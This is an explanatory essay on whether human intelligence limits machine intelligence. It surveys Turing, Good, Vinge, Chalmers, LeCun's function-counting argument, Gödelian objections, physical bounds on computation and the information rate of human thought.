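# Is human-level intelligence a ceiling for machines?

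## What does it mean to say that human intelligence is a ceiling?

In the debate about machine intelligence, a ceiling is a limit at or near the human level. A machine reaches the human level on a task when it performs the task as well as people do. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), and the philosophers who follow their work, disagree about whether that level is also a limit. Some expect machines to become superintelligent, which means far exceeding the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Others hold that machines cannot pass the human level, that they will not, or that little would change if they did.

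### Where the question comes from

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) judged that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) quotes this remark in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI, along with Turing's further claim that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

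"Feeble powers" could refer to speed, memory or depth of insight. The statistician I. J. Good was more exact in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one again, and the outcome would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

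Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, then asked in what way a machine might be better. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, has the reader imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. At that ratio the prisoner gets through a year of thought in about half a minute of the masters' time, and would sooner or later find some piece of "helpful advice" that opened the door. Vinge called a mind like this, human in kind but very fast, weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would take more than a faster clock. He admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, and offered a dog instead: run a dog's mind at enormous speed, and would a thousand years of dog life add up to any human insight? (The philosopher Nick Bostrom later worked with three forms of superintelligence: speed, collective and quality.)

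### Four claims under one name

Someone who says that machines will never surpass people may mean any of these:

- Range: machines cannot think anything that humans cannot. Any idea, proof or plan open to a machine is open to a human mind as well, given enough time and paper.
- Performance: machines cannot do better than people on tasks.
- Progress: the development of machines will stall near the human level, whatever might be possible in principle.
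- Value: going further would matter little, because the extra intelligence would buy little that anybody wants.

An accountant might be sure that a program that searches company accounts for tax deductions will never find one she couldn't understand once somebody had explained the steps. She would then accept a ceiling on range. But she may also expect the program to miss fewer deductions than any accountant alive, and next year's version to miss fewer still, with each additional deduction saving her clients money. She would then reject the other three claims. A colleague who prepares returns for people with one salary and no property could agree with her about everything except the additional savings, since those returns have no more deductions to find.

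Some of the claims imply others. Anyone who thinks that machines cannot beat people at any task must also accept the range claim, because a machine that reached a thought no human could reach would have beaten people at that task. They must also accept that progress will stop, since machines cannot be developed beyond what is possible. Neither of those claims implies the first. For example, progress might stall because money or ideas ran out, even if much better machines were possible.

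The performance claim is also plainly false if it is meant to cover every task. A pocket calculator is better than any person at long division, and machines surpassed the best human chess players long ago. The claim is only worth discussing for a stated class of tasks, usually a broad one such as scientific research or running a company.

Vinge's two kinds of superhumanity correspond to the first distinction, between performance and range. A weakly superhuman machine would break a ceiling on performance wherever speed matters, but it would not count against the range claim, because a patient enough person could reach the same thoughts. Only a strongly superhuman machine would threaten the range claim. Vinge illustrates the difference with a dog, but the example is loaded, because defenders of the range claim dispute that people could stand to any machine as dogs stand to people.

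Real positions split in the same way. The AI researcher Toby Walsh is a well-known sceptic about the singularity, which he defines as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially. Yet in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He doubts only the runaway growth, and thinks that people might have to program much of the improvement "painfully" themselves. Since he expects machines to pass the human level, even if slowly, he cannot be counted as believing in any of the four ceilings. He expects intelligence to have ultimate limits, but sees no reason to assume either that people are at or close to them or that they lie far above us.

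In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divides Good's reasoning into three steps: machines match people, then exceed the most intelligent person, then far surpass that person. He notes several ways a ceiling could block the second step. People might be as intelligent as any system could be. They might be at a local maximum, where every easy change would reduce intelligence even if very different minds could be better. Or the human ability to build minds might happen to stop at the human level. Only the first possibility rules out better performance. The other two are claims about progress, and a person could accept either while believing that far better minds than ours are possible. Chalmers finds none of the three very plausible in advance, but he doesn't rule them out.

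Chalmers also notes that people care about particular capacities, such as the capacity to do science, create weapons, bring about peace or be happy. Whether more intelligence brings more of a capacity is a separate question for each one. He suggests that, depending on how we measure intelligence, it might correlate closely with a capacity for calculation and less closely with a capacity for wisdom. A value ceiling could therefore exist for one purpose but not for another.

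### Which people set the level

Walsh complains that writers who treat human intelligence as a point to be passed don't say whose intelligence they mean. Because people differ, he prefers to speak of a probability distribution, and he asks whether a machine has to exceed the average human or the smartest human ever. Chalmers defines three levels for his own argument. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

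Whether the tax program is above the human level depends on which people it is compared with, and on what time and tools they have. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of accounts contains 100 deductions and the program finds 90. The program is far above a typical adult, who finds 20, and slightly above the best specialist in the country, who finds 85. It is below a team of specialists with a week to spare, who find 97, and below the same team using the program, who find 99.

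Good's definition and Chalmers's ladder both compare the machine with individuals, which is a lower standard than it may seem. A machine could be better than any living mathematician and still accomplish less in a decade than thousands of them who read and correct one another's work.

The bar rises further if human intelligence includes what people can do with tools. In 1993 Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He called this route to superhuman intelligence "intelligence amplification" and thought it very likely easier than building a mind from nothing. Chalmers instead sets the human baseline at current standards and stipulates that a mind with non-biological components, such as a brain implant, counts as artificial. Under that rule, a sufficiently enhanced person would count as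 a machine surpassing humans, while a looser rule would count the same person as a human keeping up with machines.

The last comparison class is people using AI. A person with access to a machine can at least match it by submitting its answer. If "human level" includes such people, it rises with every new machine, and no machine can exceed it for long. Human level would then be a ceiling by definition, and calling it one would tell us nothing about machines. The comparison can still show whether a person improves on what the machine does alone, but not whether the machine has surpassed the person.

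### Some ideas from the theory of computation

Several arguments for and against a ceiling rest on results about what any computer can do, and those results began with the idea of a human clerk following rules. An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a worker could carry out with pen and paper and without judgement. In the 1940s, a "computer" could still be a person who did this for a living. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) explains the electronic computer by comparing it to a human one, who has an unlimited supply of paper and follows fixed rules from a book, with "no authority to deviate from them in any detail".

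The Turing machine is a simplified model of the same clerk. Turing (1936) introduced it in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* to define which numbers are "calculable by finite means". He imagined a device that moves along a paper tape divided into squares, reading one square at a time and consulting a finite table that fixes what to write there, which way to move and what condition to be in next. A short table is enough to add one to a binary number. The device starts at the right-hand digit. If the square holds a 1, it writes 0, steps left and repeats; if the square holds a 0 or is blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it produces 1100 (twelve).

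Nearly all computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that longer tables of this kind cover everything a clerk could ever calculate by rule. The thesis has no proof, because "what a clerk could calculate" is an informal idea. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) quotes Turing's description of the thesis's status as "between a theorem and a definition". Fox argues that present physics supports a stronger version, in which no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine can. Some well-defined problems are beyond any Turing machine, including the halting problem, which is to decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. If Fox is right, no machine will solve it, however intelligent. The same limit applies to the clerk, but that gives no reason to think the clerk and the machine are otherwise equal.

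A universal machine can do the work of any other machine because it can store the other machine's table of rules in its memory as data. Every ordinary computer is universal, apart from the finite size of its memory. Turing concluded that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, "considerations of speed apart". His example was the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century but never finished. Turing estimated that it would have been about a hundredth as fast as the Manchester computer of 1950. With enough storage, the Engine could have done any calculation the Manchester machine did, but a job that took the Manchester machine one day would have taken the Engine more than three months.

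*Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times* (Svozil, 2019) repeats Turing's remark that a person who has writing materials and an eraser, and who keeps strictly to the rules, is also in effect a universal machine. A person therefore shares with a computer the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. The time needed can differ greatly. A processor that takes a billion steps a second does in one second what would take a clerk, working at one step a second without sleep, nearly 32 years. Universality therefore bears on the claim about range, while performance depends on the time and memory required.

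Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor at each step, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. The number of possible combinations grows this way as elements are added, which is usually called combinatorial explosion. A finite-state system can be in only a limited number of distinguishable states, and for a computer memory that number doubles with each added binary digit. Turing credited the Manchester machine with about 165,000 binary digits, and so with 2 to the power 165,000 states, a number roughly 50,000 digits long. For comparison, he considered 100 sheets of paper with room for 1,500 decimal digits on each, which can be filled in 10 to the power 150,000 ways. One more sheet adds 1 per cent to the paper but multiplies the number of ways by 10 to the power 1,500.

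People also use the word "exponential", more loosely, in forecasts of machine intelligence. Walsh points out that a quantity growing as 2^t is finite at every moment, whereas 1/(1−t) goes to infinity as t approaches 1, and that many believers in a singularity argue only for exponential growth. He adds that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The same record of progress can therefore look explosive or steady, depending on the scale.

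Most measured comparisons between people and machines come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. A benchmark's "human score" is the score of the particular people who took it, under the conditions they had. Every benchmark that counts correct answers has a top mark. Svozil expects machines to reach the maximum on human intelligence tests, after which people will have to devise new ones. When a person and a machine both score 100 out of 100, their scores don't show which of them is better, or by how much. Psychologists call this limitation of the test a ceiling effect.

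## In what sense is a mind a finite combinatorial system?

One short argument against a ceiling starts from the size of the brain:

1. A brain can be in only a limited number of distinguishable states.
2. Each of those states is a combination of the states of the brain's parts, so their number grows exponentially with the number of parts.
3. A system with more parts could therefore be in more states than any human brain.
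4. So the human mind is not the greatest mind that logic permits.

The conclusion is probably true, but it leaves open whether a larger mind would be much better than ours at anything useful. Some philosophers and mathematicians reject the idea that a mind is a finite combinatorial system, because they think a mind does something no computer can do.

### Finitely many states

In his 1936 model of a clerk, Turing assumed that only finitely many of the clerk's "states of mind" matter, and he represented them by the machine's changing condition. If there were infinitely many, he reasoned, some would be so alike that the clerk would confuse them. He made the same argument about symbols, since a square of paper has room for only so much ink. A clerk who seems to need more complicated states of mind can write more on the paper instead.

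For readers who disliked talk of states of mind, Turing offered an alternative based on written notes. A clerk doing a calculation can always stop, forget the work, and resume later from a note on how to continue. If such a note is enough at every stage, then a note can hold everything in the clerk's mind that matters to the calculation.

This covers a person calculating by rule. It doesn't obviously cover a person composing a fugue, whose states of mind might be too finely graded to list. Physics gives a more general reason to think that a mind has finitely many states. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed that a region of space with radius R and energy E can contain at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits of information, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. *Why I Am Not a Super Turing Machine* (Lokhorst, 2000) rewrites this limit for an object of mass M as kMR,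 where k is about 2.58 × 10^43 bits per kilogram per metre. If we treat a brain as a ball of 1.5 kilograms with a radius of 6.7 centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits, so the brain has at most 2^(2.6 × 10^42) distinguishable states.

The philosopher Lokhorst concludes that a Turing machine, with its unlimited tape, would not fit inside his body. Only a finite automaton, a system with a limited number of states that follows fixed rules, would fit. He considers the objection that Bekenstein derived his bound from black hole physics, which still lacks a complete theory, and replies that the bound had survived twenty years of scrutiny. The argument works with any finite limit, so it doesn't depend on the exact figure.

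The limit is also far too high to serve as an estimate of what a brain can hold. A jar of jam with the same mass and radius has the same limit, because the formula ignores how the matter is organised. Nearly all the states it allows differ only in microscopic details that don't affect thought. Brains are also noisy. Lokhorst cites a proof by Wolfgang Maass and Eduardo Sontag that networks of analogue neurons with common kinds of noise cannot even recognise every pattern that a finite automaton can, so these networks cannot make use of very fine differences between states.

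Counting the brain's connections gives a closer estimate. *Hostages* (2026) gives the brain about 8.6 × 10^10 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect one another. If each synapse holds 32 bits, which is a guess, the lower synapse count gives 3.2 × 10^15 bits, or 400 terabytes. That is about 10^-27 of the Bekenstein limit.

Lokhorst adds that no experiment could show a brain to be anything more than a finite automaton. Over any finite period its neurons take only finitely many values, at least if they work in discrete steps, and a copy restricted to those values would behave the same way. The finite hypothesis therefore can't be refuted by experiment, but this doesn't prove it true. One might still prefer an infinite model for its elegance, as astronomers prefer ellipses to combinations of circles. Lokhorst replies that nobody has yet given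 such a reason for preferring an infinite model of the brain.

### Many thoughts from few parts

A finite system can produce an enormous variety of thoughts. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this point about language in the 1950s. A speaker knows a finite number of words and rules, yet there is no longest sentence, because anyone can make any sentence longer by putting "Mary thinks that" in front of it.

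The psychologist Steven Pinker estimated the number of possible sentences in *The Language Instinct* (1994). If a speaker breaks off at a random point in a sentence, about ten words on average could come next, so there are at least 10^20 possible twenty-word sentences. A child who tried to learn them one by one, at five seconds each, would need about 16 trillion years. Children instead learn words and the rules for combining them.

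Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn extended the argument from sentences to thoughts in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If thoughts were unrelated items, like entries in a phrase book, a person might be able to think one without being able to think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that thoughts have parts that the mind can rearrange. They aimed the argument at the neural networks of the time, which they believed lacked such parts. The argument has the advantage of not assuming infinitely long thoughts, since even a mind with a very small capacity could show the same pattern.

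Chomsky also argued that no finite-state device could generate exactly the sentences of English, because pairs such as "if" and "then" can be nested to any depth. This seems to contradict the idea that a speaker is a finite-state device. Matching brackets poses the same problem. Suppose a device with N states reads a row of opening brackets and must then check that the same number of closing brackets follows. There are N + 1 counts from 0 to N, so at least two of them leave the device in the same state. If the closing brackets that follow match one of those two counts, the device gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one.

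The contradiction disappears once we separate the rules from the speaker. Chomsky's grammar describes what a speaker knows, leaving out memory limits. Actual speakers reach those limits quickly. Most people can't understand "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" at normal speed, even though it is grammatical.

The bracket example shows one exact sense in which more states bring more ability, since a device with twice as many states can count roughly twice as far before it fails. But the number of states in a brain rarely limits what a person can do. Someone who read one bracket a second for 80 years would read about 2.5 billion, and 32 bits would be enough to store that count.

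Pinker's figure is also not a direct measure of intelligence. Each additional word multiplies the number of possible sentences by ten. A speaker who can manage 21 words can therefore produce ten times as many sentences as one who stops at 20, but nobody would call her ten times as intelligent. More combinations can even be a burden. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that the work of checking a set of beliefs for consistency can grow exponentially with the number of beliefs.

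### LeCun's count

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used a count of this kind to argue that human intelligence isn't general. In December 2025 he called general intelligence an illusion, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that brains are general "in the Turing Machine sense", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. LeCun replied on X with some arithmetic.

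He took the optic nerve of one eye, which has about a million fibres, and supposed that each fibre is either on or off. A visual task such as "is there a cat in view?" is then a Boolean function, a rule that assigns yes or no to each possible pattern of a million bits. With two fibres there are four patterns, and since each pattern can have either answer, there are 2^4 = 16 functions. With ten fibres there are 1,024 patterns and about 10^308 functions. With a million fibres there are 2^1,000,000 patterns, or about 10^301,030, and the number of functions is 2 to the power of that number.

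He then asked how many of these functions a brain could compute. He assumed 10^14 synapses with 32 bits each, so 3.2 × 10^15 bits specify the entire brain. Two brains with the same specification compute the same function, so brains can compute at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different functions. This is a share of all possible functions too small to write down in any ordinary way.

LeCun had been making the argument in conversation for years. In the interview transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, he says that the visual cortex can compute only a "tiny sliver" of the possible functions. (The transcript gives their number as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of input patterns.)

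The same shrinkage appears in a single model neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. With two inputs, it can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions, all except "exactly one input is on" and its opposite. With four inputs it can compute 1,882 of 65,536, and with five, 94,572 of about 4.3 billion. *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026) defines the capacity of such a neuron as the base-two logarithm of the number of functions it can compute. LeCun's 3.2 × 10^15 is an upper limit on the same quantity for a whole brain.

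Simulations, as well as theory, show that a network with more neurons can compute functions that a smaller one can't. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports on small networks trained to compute Boolean functions. Fully connected networks of up to four neurons learned essentially all of them. Larger networks did badly on functions picked at random, and those with fewer connections did worse. With additional neurons, the sparse networks could learn functions of arbitrary complexity.

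A system that can compute every yes/no function of n inputs needs at least 2^n bits, one for each possible input pattern. By LeCun's figures, a brain has enough bits for 51 inputs but not 52, and each doubling of memory adds only one input.

| System | Bits | Number of inputs for which every yes/no function could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial network with 10^12 parameters, at 32 bits each | 3.2 × 10^13 | 44 |
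| Human brain, by LeCun's figures | 3.2 × 10^15 | 51 |
| Brain-sized object at the Bekenstein limit | 2.6 × 10^42 | 140 |
| One bit for every atom in the observable universe | about 10^80 | 265 |
| Requirement for one optic nerve | about 10^301,030 | 1,000,000 |

The first row uses 10^12 parameters, the top of the range that *Hostages* gives for the largest current networks (10^11 to 10^12). Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and people often compare them to synapses, though the comparison is crude. LeCun's figure of 32 bits per synapse is also crude, but the result barely depends on it. If each synapse held a thousand times as many bits, the result for the brain would rise by only ten inputs.

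### What the count leaves out

By the table's measure, a brain is extremely limited, but so is everything else. Even a computer built from all the atoms in the universe would cover only an infinitesimal share of the functions of one optic nerve. LeCun's argument therefore establishes beyond reasonable doubt that the human mind is not a logical maximum, but it cannot show that any machine would be noticeably less limited than we are.

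In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, repeat the claim that people can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of the possible functions. They add that this holds even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, because real brains have finite memory, time and attention. They also deny that a machine could be good at everything computable, since finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave almost nothing for each. They still expect machines to exceed people at the things that matter, and they define their goal for the field in those terms. The tiny fraction of functions that people can represent can't be the basis for that expectation, because machines are limited in the same way.

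This count also ranks systems in the wrong order in cases where we know the answer. The largest networks have between a hundred and ten thousand times fewer adjustable parts than a brain. A strong chess program takes up less than a gigabyte, while LeCun's figures allow 400,000 gigabytes for the brain of Magnus Carlsen. Goldfeder and colleagues describe Carlsen as widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, yet the program beats him easily, and they point out that such a program isn't even difficult to write. Success at chess depends on how well a system uses its states on that particular problem, which a count of all the functions it might have computed instead doesn't measure.

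Almost all of the counted functions are also patternless. A typical Boolean function on a screen of a million black or white dots is like one made by tossing a coin for every possible picture to decide whether the answer is yes or no. Fewer than one function in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than its full list of answers, because there are too few short descriptions for all the functions. The full list has about 10^301,030 entries, more than anything in nature could store.

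Nobody could learn such a function, either. The coin tosses are independent, so the answers for a billion pictures carry no information about the answer for the next one. A human and a superintelligence would each get half of the new pictures right, on average. This is the idea behind the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which Goldfeder and colleagues also cite. Averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally, no method beats any other. If intelligence meant average performance over that set, every mind would be equally intelligent, and the question of a ceiling would not arise.

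The blog post *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025) made a similar complaint a few days before LeCun published his figures. It objects that his conclusion is trivial if the comparison includes every possible problem in every possible universe. People ordinarily use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to become competent in new areas by learning, which is possible only if there is some structure to learn.

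LeCun gave a reply of sorts in the earlier interview. He suggests that we believe the functions we can't compute are patternless because we can't imagine tasks outside our own comprehension. In his example, we describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature and treat the rest of its state as disorder, but the molecules might be moving in a strongly structured way that we are "just not wired to perceive".

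Some cases do fit this suggestion. A message encrypted with a good modern cipher looks random, but a key of a few hundred bits turns it back into plain text. LeCun's other example in the interview is a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts the optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. He is sure that even an infant's visual cortex would never learn to see properly again, because its neurons connect mainly to their neighbours and the scrambling would separate neighbouring points in the image. A computer could undo the scrambling by detecting which fibres tend to change together, since neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness. Unscrambling the fibres is therefore a function with a simple structure and an obvious use that, if LeCun is right about the cortex, a machine could learn and a brain could not.

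There may well be useful functions beyond an unaided human brain, but we have to find examples one at a time. The immense number of possible functions is no evidence of how many useful ones we lack, just as the number of possible strings of letters is no evidence of how many good novels remain to be written.

### The objection that minds do not compute

The argument so far assumes that a large enough finite machine could match a mind. Several writers deny this. If they are right, the human mind could be finite in some respects and still be impossible for any computer to match.

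Kurt Gödel, whose work in logic had prepared the way for Turing's, objected to Turing's 1936 premise. In a note from around 1972, he wrote that Turing had failed to consider that the mind keeps developing as it is used. Gödel argued that a person may have only finitely many states of mind at each stage, but that this number might grow without limit as mathematicians come to understand more abstract concepts. The process, he thought, might then do more than any fixed procedure could.

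Gödel's objection doesn't seem to apply to Turing's analysis, which describes a clerk doing a calculation by rules set in advance. It also conflicts with the physical argument if taken as a claim about minds in general. However much a person learns, her brain has the same finite set of possible states, and it will enter only some of them before she dies. Unlimited mental growth would require either an unlimited brain or a mind that is something more than the brain. Gödel was willing to believe the latter, but few scientists would agree with him.

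The best-known attempt to prove that people surpass computers is based on Gödel's most famous result. In 1931 he showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, usually called G, for any set of axioms and rules that covers ordinary arithmetic and that a machine could apply. G is true exactly when those axioms and rules cannot prove it. If they are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, they can't prove G, so G is true.

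In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher John Lucas argued that no computer is equivalent to a human mind. A computer that proves theorems is in effect a set of axioms and rules, so it has its own G, which it can't prove. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this G is true, so she isn't equivalent to that computer, and the same argument applies to every other computer. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument at length in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He inferred that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in a future theory of quantum gravity.

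Gödel's reasoning shows the mathematician only that G is true if the rules are consistent, and the computer can prove that too. To assert G outright, she has to know that the rules are consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that she may have no way of finding this out if the machine is complicated enough. A set of rules that captured everything a human mathematician might accept would be very complicated. It might also be inconsistent, because mathematicians make mistakes and sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. Turing had already remarked in 1950 that people who cite the limits of machines assume without proof that the human intellect has no such limits.

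Lokhorst says of arguments like Lucas's that he has "never understood why some people find them attractive". He answers them with a passage by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. A person receives only a finite sequence of stimuli in a lifetime, so in principle one could build a machine that gave that person's response to every such sequence. A machine built this way for Lucas would behave exactly as he did, including when he wrote about Gödel. Minsky's point is that nothing in a person's behaviour could prove that the person does more than a finite machine. The reply is logically sound, but building the machine as a table would be absurdly impractical. A table with a row for each pattern that one eye might send at a single moment would already need LeCun's 10^301,030 rows.

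The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann accepts that minds go beyond Turing machines. An ordinary Turing machine has a fixed table of rules and receives its whole input at the start, while a mind keeps taking in new information and changes as it does so. In *A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence* (2012), Wiedermann models minds as evolving systems whose changes need not follow any computable rule. He finds an infinite hierarchy of these systems, with some levels above the human one, but argues that even exponential growth in computing power would not take a machine up to those levels.

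This is because he places the upper limit of human-level intelligence at a class of problems called Σ2, which is harder than the halting problem. To show that a program halts, you can run it and wait. A typical Σ2 question is whether a program has at least one input on which it runs forever. Even if you knew the right input, running the program on it would never confirm the answer. The difficulty of some problems in this class grows faster than any computable function, so faster computers barely help.

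This position is unusual because it denies that minds are Turing machines but still ends in something like a ceiling. Its weakness is that the hierarchy sorts problems by what happens as their size grows without limit, and no person has ever had to answer questions of unlimited size. No observation shows people solving problems that a computer can't. The extra power also wouldn't necessarily be unique to people. If it comes from the stream of information from the world, a computer with cameras and an internet connection has access to the same stream.

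Lokhorst makes a similar point with the human genome. If the brain had powers beyond those of any Turing machine, those powers could not come from its genes, because the genome holds a finite amount of information and an uncomputable ingredient needs an infinite amount. The ingredient would have to come from physics or chemistry. Penrose might say that only the brain can use it. Lokhorst compares this to Descartes's belief that the brain is the only organ in contact with an immaterial soul, and asks what would make the brain so special.

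In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith appeal to a more practical kind of mathematics. Rapaport (2023) sets out their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* They argue that the brain is a complex system whose behaviour depends on a long history, and that averages over space or time lose essential information about it. No mathematical model can predict such a system, because the errors of any approximation grow exponentially. But the only way to engineer human-level intelligence, they say, is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a predictive model. They conclude that no machine can match our intelligence, let alone exceed it.

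William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, attacks both of the main premises. He answers the claim about mathematics by distinguishing between having no known method and there being no possible method. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof about complex systems comparable to the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable. They survey existing methods, find them inadequate, and cite physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg for the view that no sufficient revolution in mathematics will come. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus. He also points out that a textbook they rely on describes complex systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

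His objection to the claim about emulation seems stronger, because it would hold even if the mathematics were hopeless. Emulating a brain means copying how it works in detail, while simulating it, in Rapaport's sense, means only producing the same results by any method. AI needs only an approximate simulation, since human ability covers a range and a machine has to get somewhere within it. Requiring perfect prediction would also exclude people. Two sisters can both be intelligent even though neither is a copy of the other or can predict in detail what the other will do tomorrow. Landgrebe and Smith require that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, whereas Rapaport asks only whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

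He compares their case to an argument that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. The comparison is fair to the logic, though it implies that somebody still had to invent the rocket. Their prediction that it would be impossible even to begin collecting the data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation has held up less well. In July 2023, Rapaport observed that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he denied that it understood what it was saying.

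If one of these objections were sound, human level would be a ceiling for computers, but which abilities it limited would depend on the objection. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would keep computers below people in general intelligence, but not in chess and other narrow tasks. Lucas's would apply to mathematical insight and whatever else depends on it. A program could still outdo every accountant at finding tax deductions, because that job requires no uncomputable step.

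A ceiling for computers would not be a ceiling for everything people might build. Penrose accepted that an artificial device might be truly intelligent if it used the same non-computable physics as the brain. If engineers learned to build such a device, they could probably make one larger than a human brain.

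## What limits human thinking, and how far off are the physical limits?

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Some limits on human thought come from facts like these, which have little to do with thinking itself. Other limits come from physics and apply to every computer. People don't seem to be close to the physical limits on any measure that anyone has calculated. If they were, machines would have little room to do better. However, the measures used for this comparison cover only operations and energy, and nobody knows how to convert either into intelligence.

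### Slow parts in a small space

Neurons signal to one another by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. In the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, a neuron fires only a few times a second on average (Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). A transistor in an ordinary processor can switch billions of times a second. The comparison overstates the difference, because a neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires.

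Spikes travel along fibres called axons at 75 metres a second at most, according to *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of a popular e-book about AI. At that top speed, a signal needs two milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light covers 600 kilometres in that time, so a machine as wide as a country could in principle pass signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does. The chapter also cites an estimate that the brain can't rapidly perform any computation that needs more than a hundred steps in sequence. Each neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so a decision made in half a second leaves time for roughly a hundred responses in a row. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once.

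Twenty watts is about a fifth of what a resting body uses, and a much hungrier brain would have needed more food than our ancestors could reliably find. Birth also limits the brain's size, since a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. (Some anthropologists think the energy cost of pregnancy matters more.)

Working memory, the store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about, is also limited. The psychologist George Miller (1956) put its capacity at about seven items, give or take two. Nelson Cowan (2001) argued that the figure is closer to four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. Grouping makes a large difference. The nine letters FBICIANSA, for example, are hard to hold in mind until one sees them as the names of three American agencies. Miller's number also came from experiments in which people identified a single tone or brightness. *Form and Function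 in Information for Visual Perception* gives the average capacity in such experiments as about 2.5 bits, enough to tell apart only five or six categories.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister used many such measurements to estimate an overall speed limit for human behaviour. They measure information in bits, and one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

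Finger speed doesn't seem to limit the typist. In blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions, people study a scrambled cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second, with almost no need for fast movement. A champion at memorising a shuffled pack of cards took in 18 bits a second.

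The figure of 10 bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from 5 for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects. *The restless brain* reports an estimate of 100 or less for conscious awareness. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but thought that unconscious processes such as walking might have much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

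The measure is also narrower than it sounds. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) defines it as the uncertainty about the outcome of a task that a person can remove each second. Striking a key harder doesn't add to it, because the text stays the same, and neither does thinking harder about a choice. A chess grandmaster who spends 20 minutes choosing among 35 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.004 bits a second, although she may be thinking as hard as she ever has. So a machine with a thousand times a person's throughput isn't necessarily a better thinker.

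Zheng and Meister find the low rate puzzling because the brain's parts are so much faster than the whole. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. A single cortical neuron, at about two bits a spike, can transmit roughly as much as an entire person. Part of the explanation is that people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine moves one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains first evolved to steer one body through one place and that thought is built on the same design. Meister told Scientific American that the reason people can't have a thousand thoughts in parallel is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about".

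If the limit lies in thought itself, a faster connection to a computer won't remove it. Elon Musk has said his company Neuralink exists to solve a "bandwidth problem" between brains and machines. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, a rate a telephone can already handle. This counts against the hope that implants would let people keep pace with machines.

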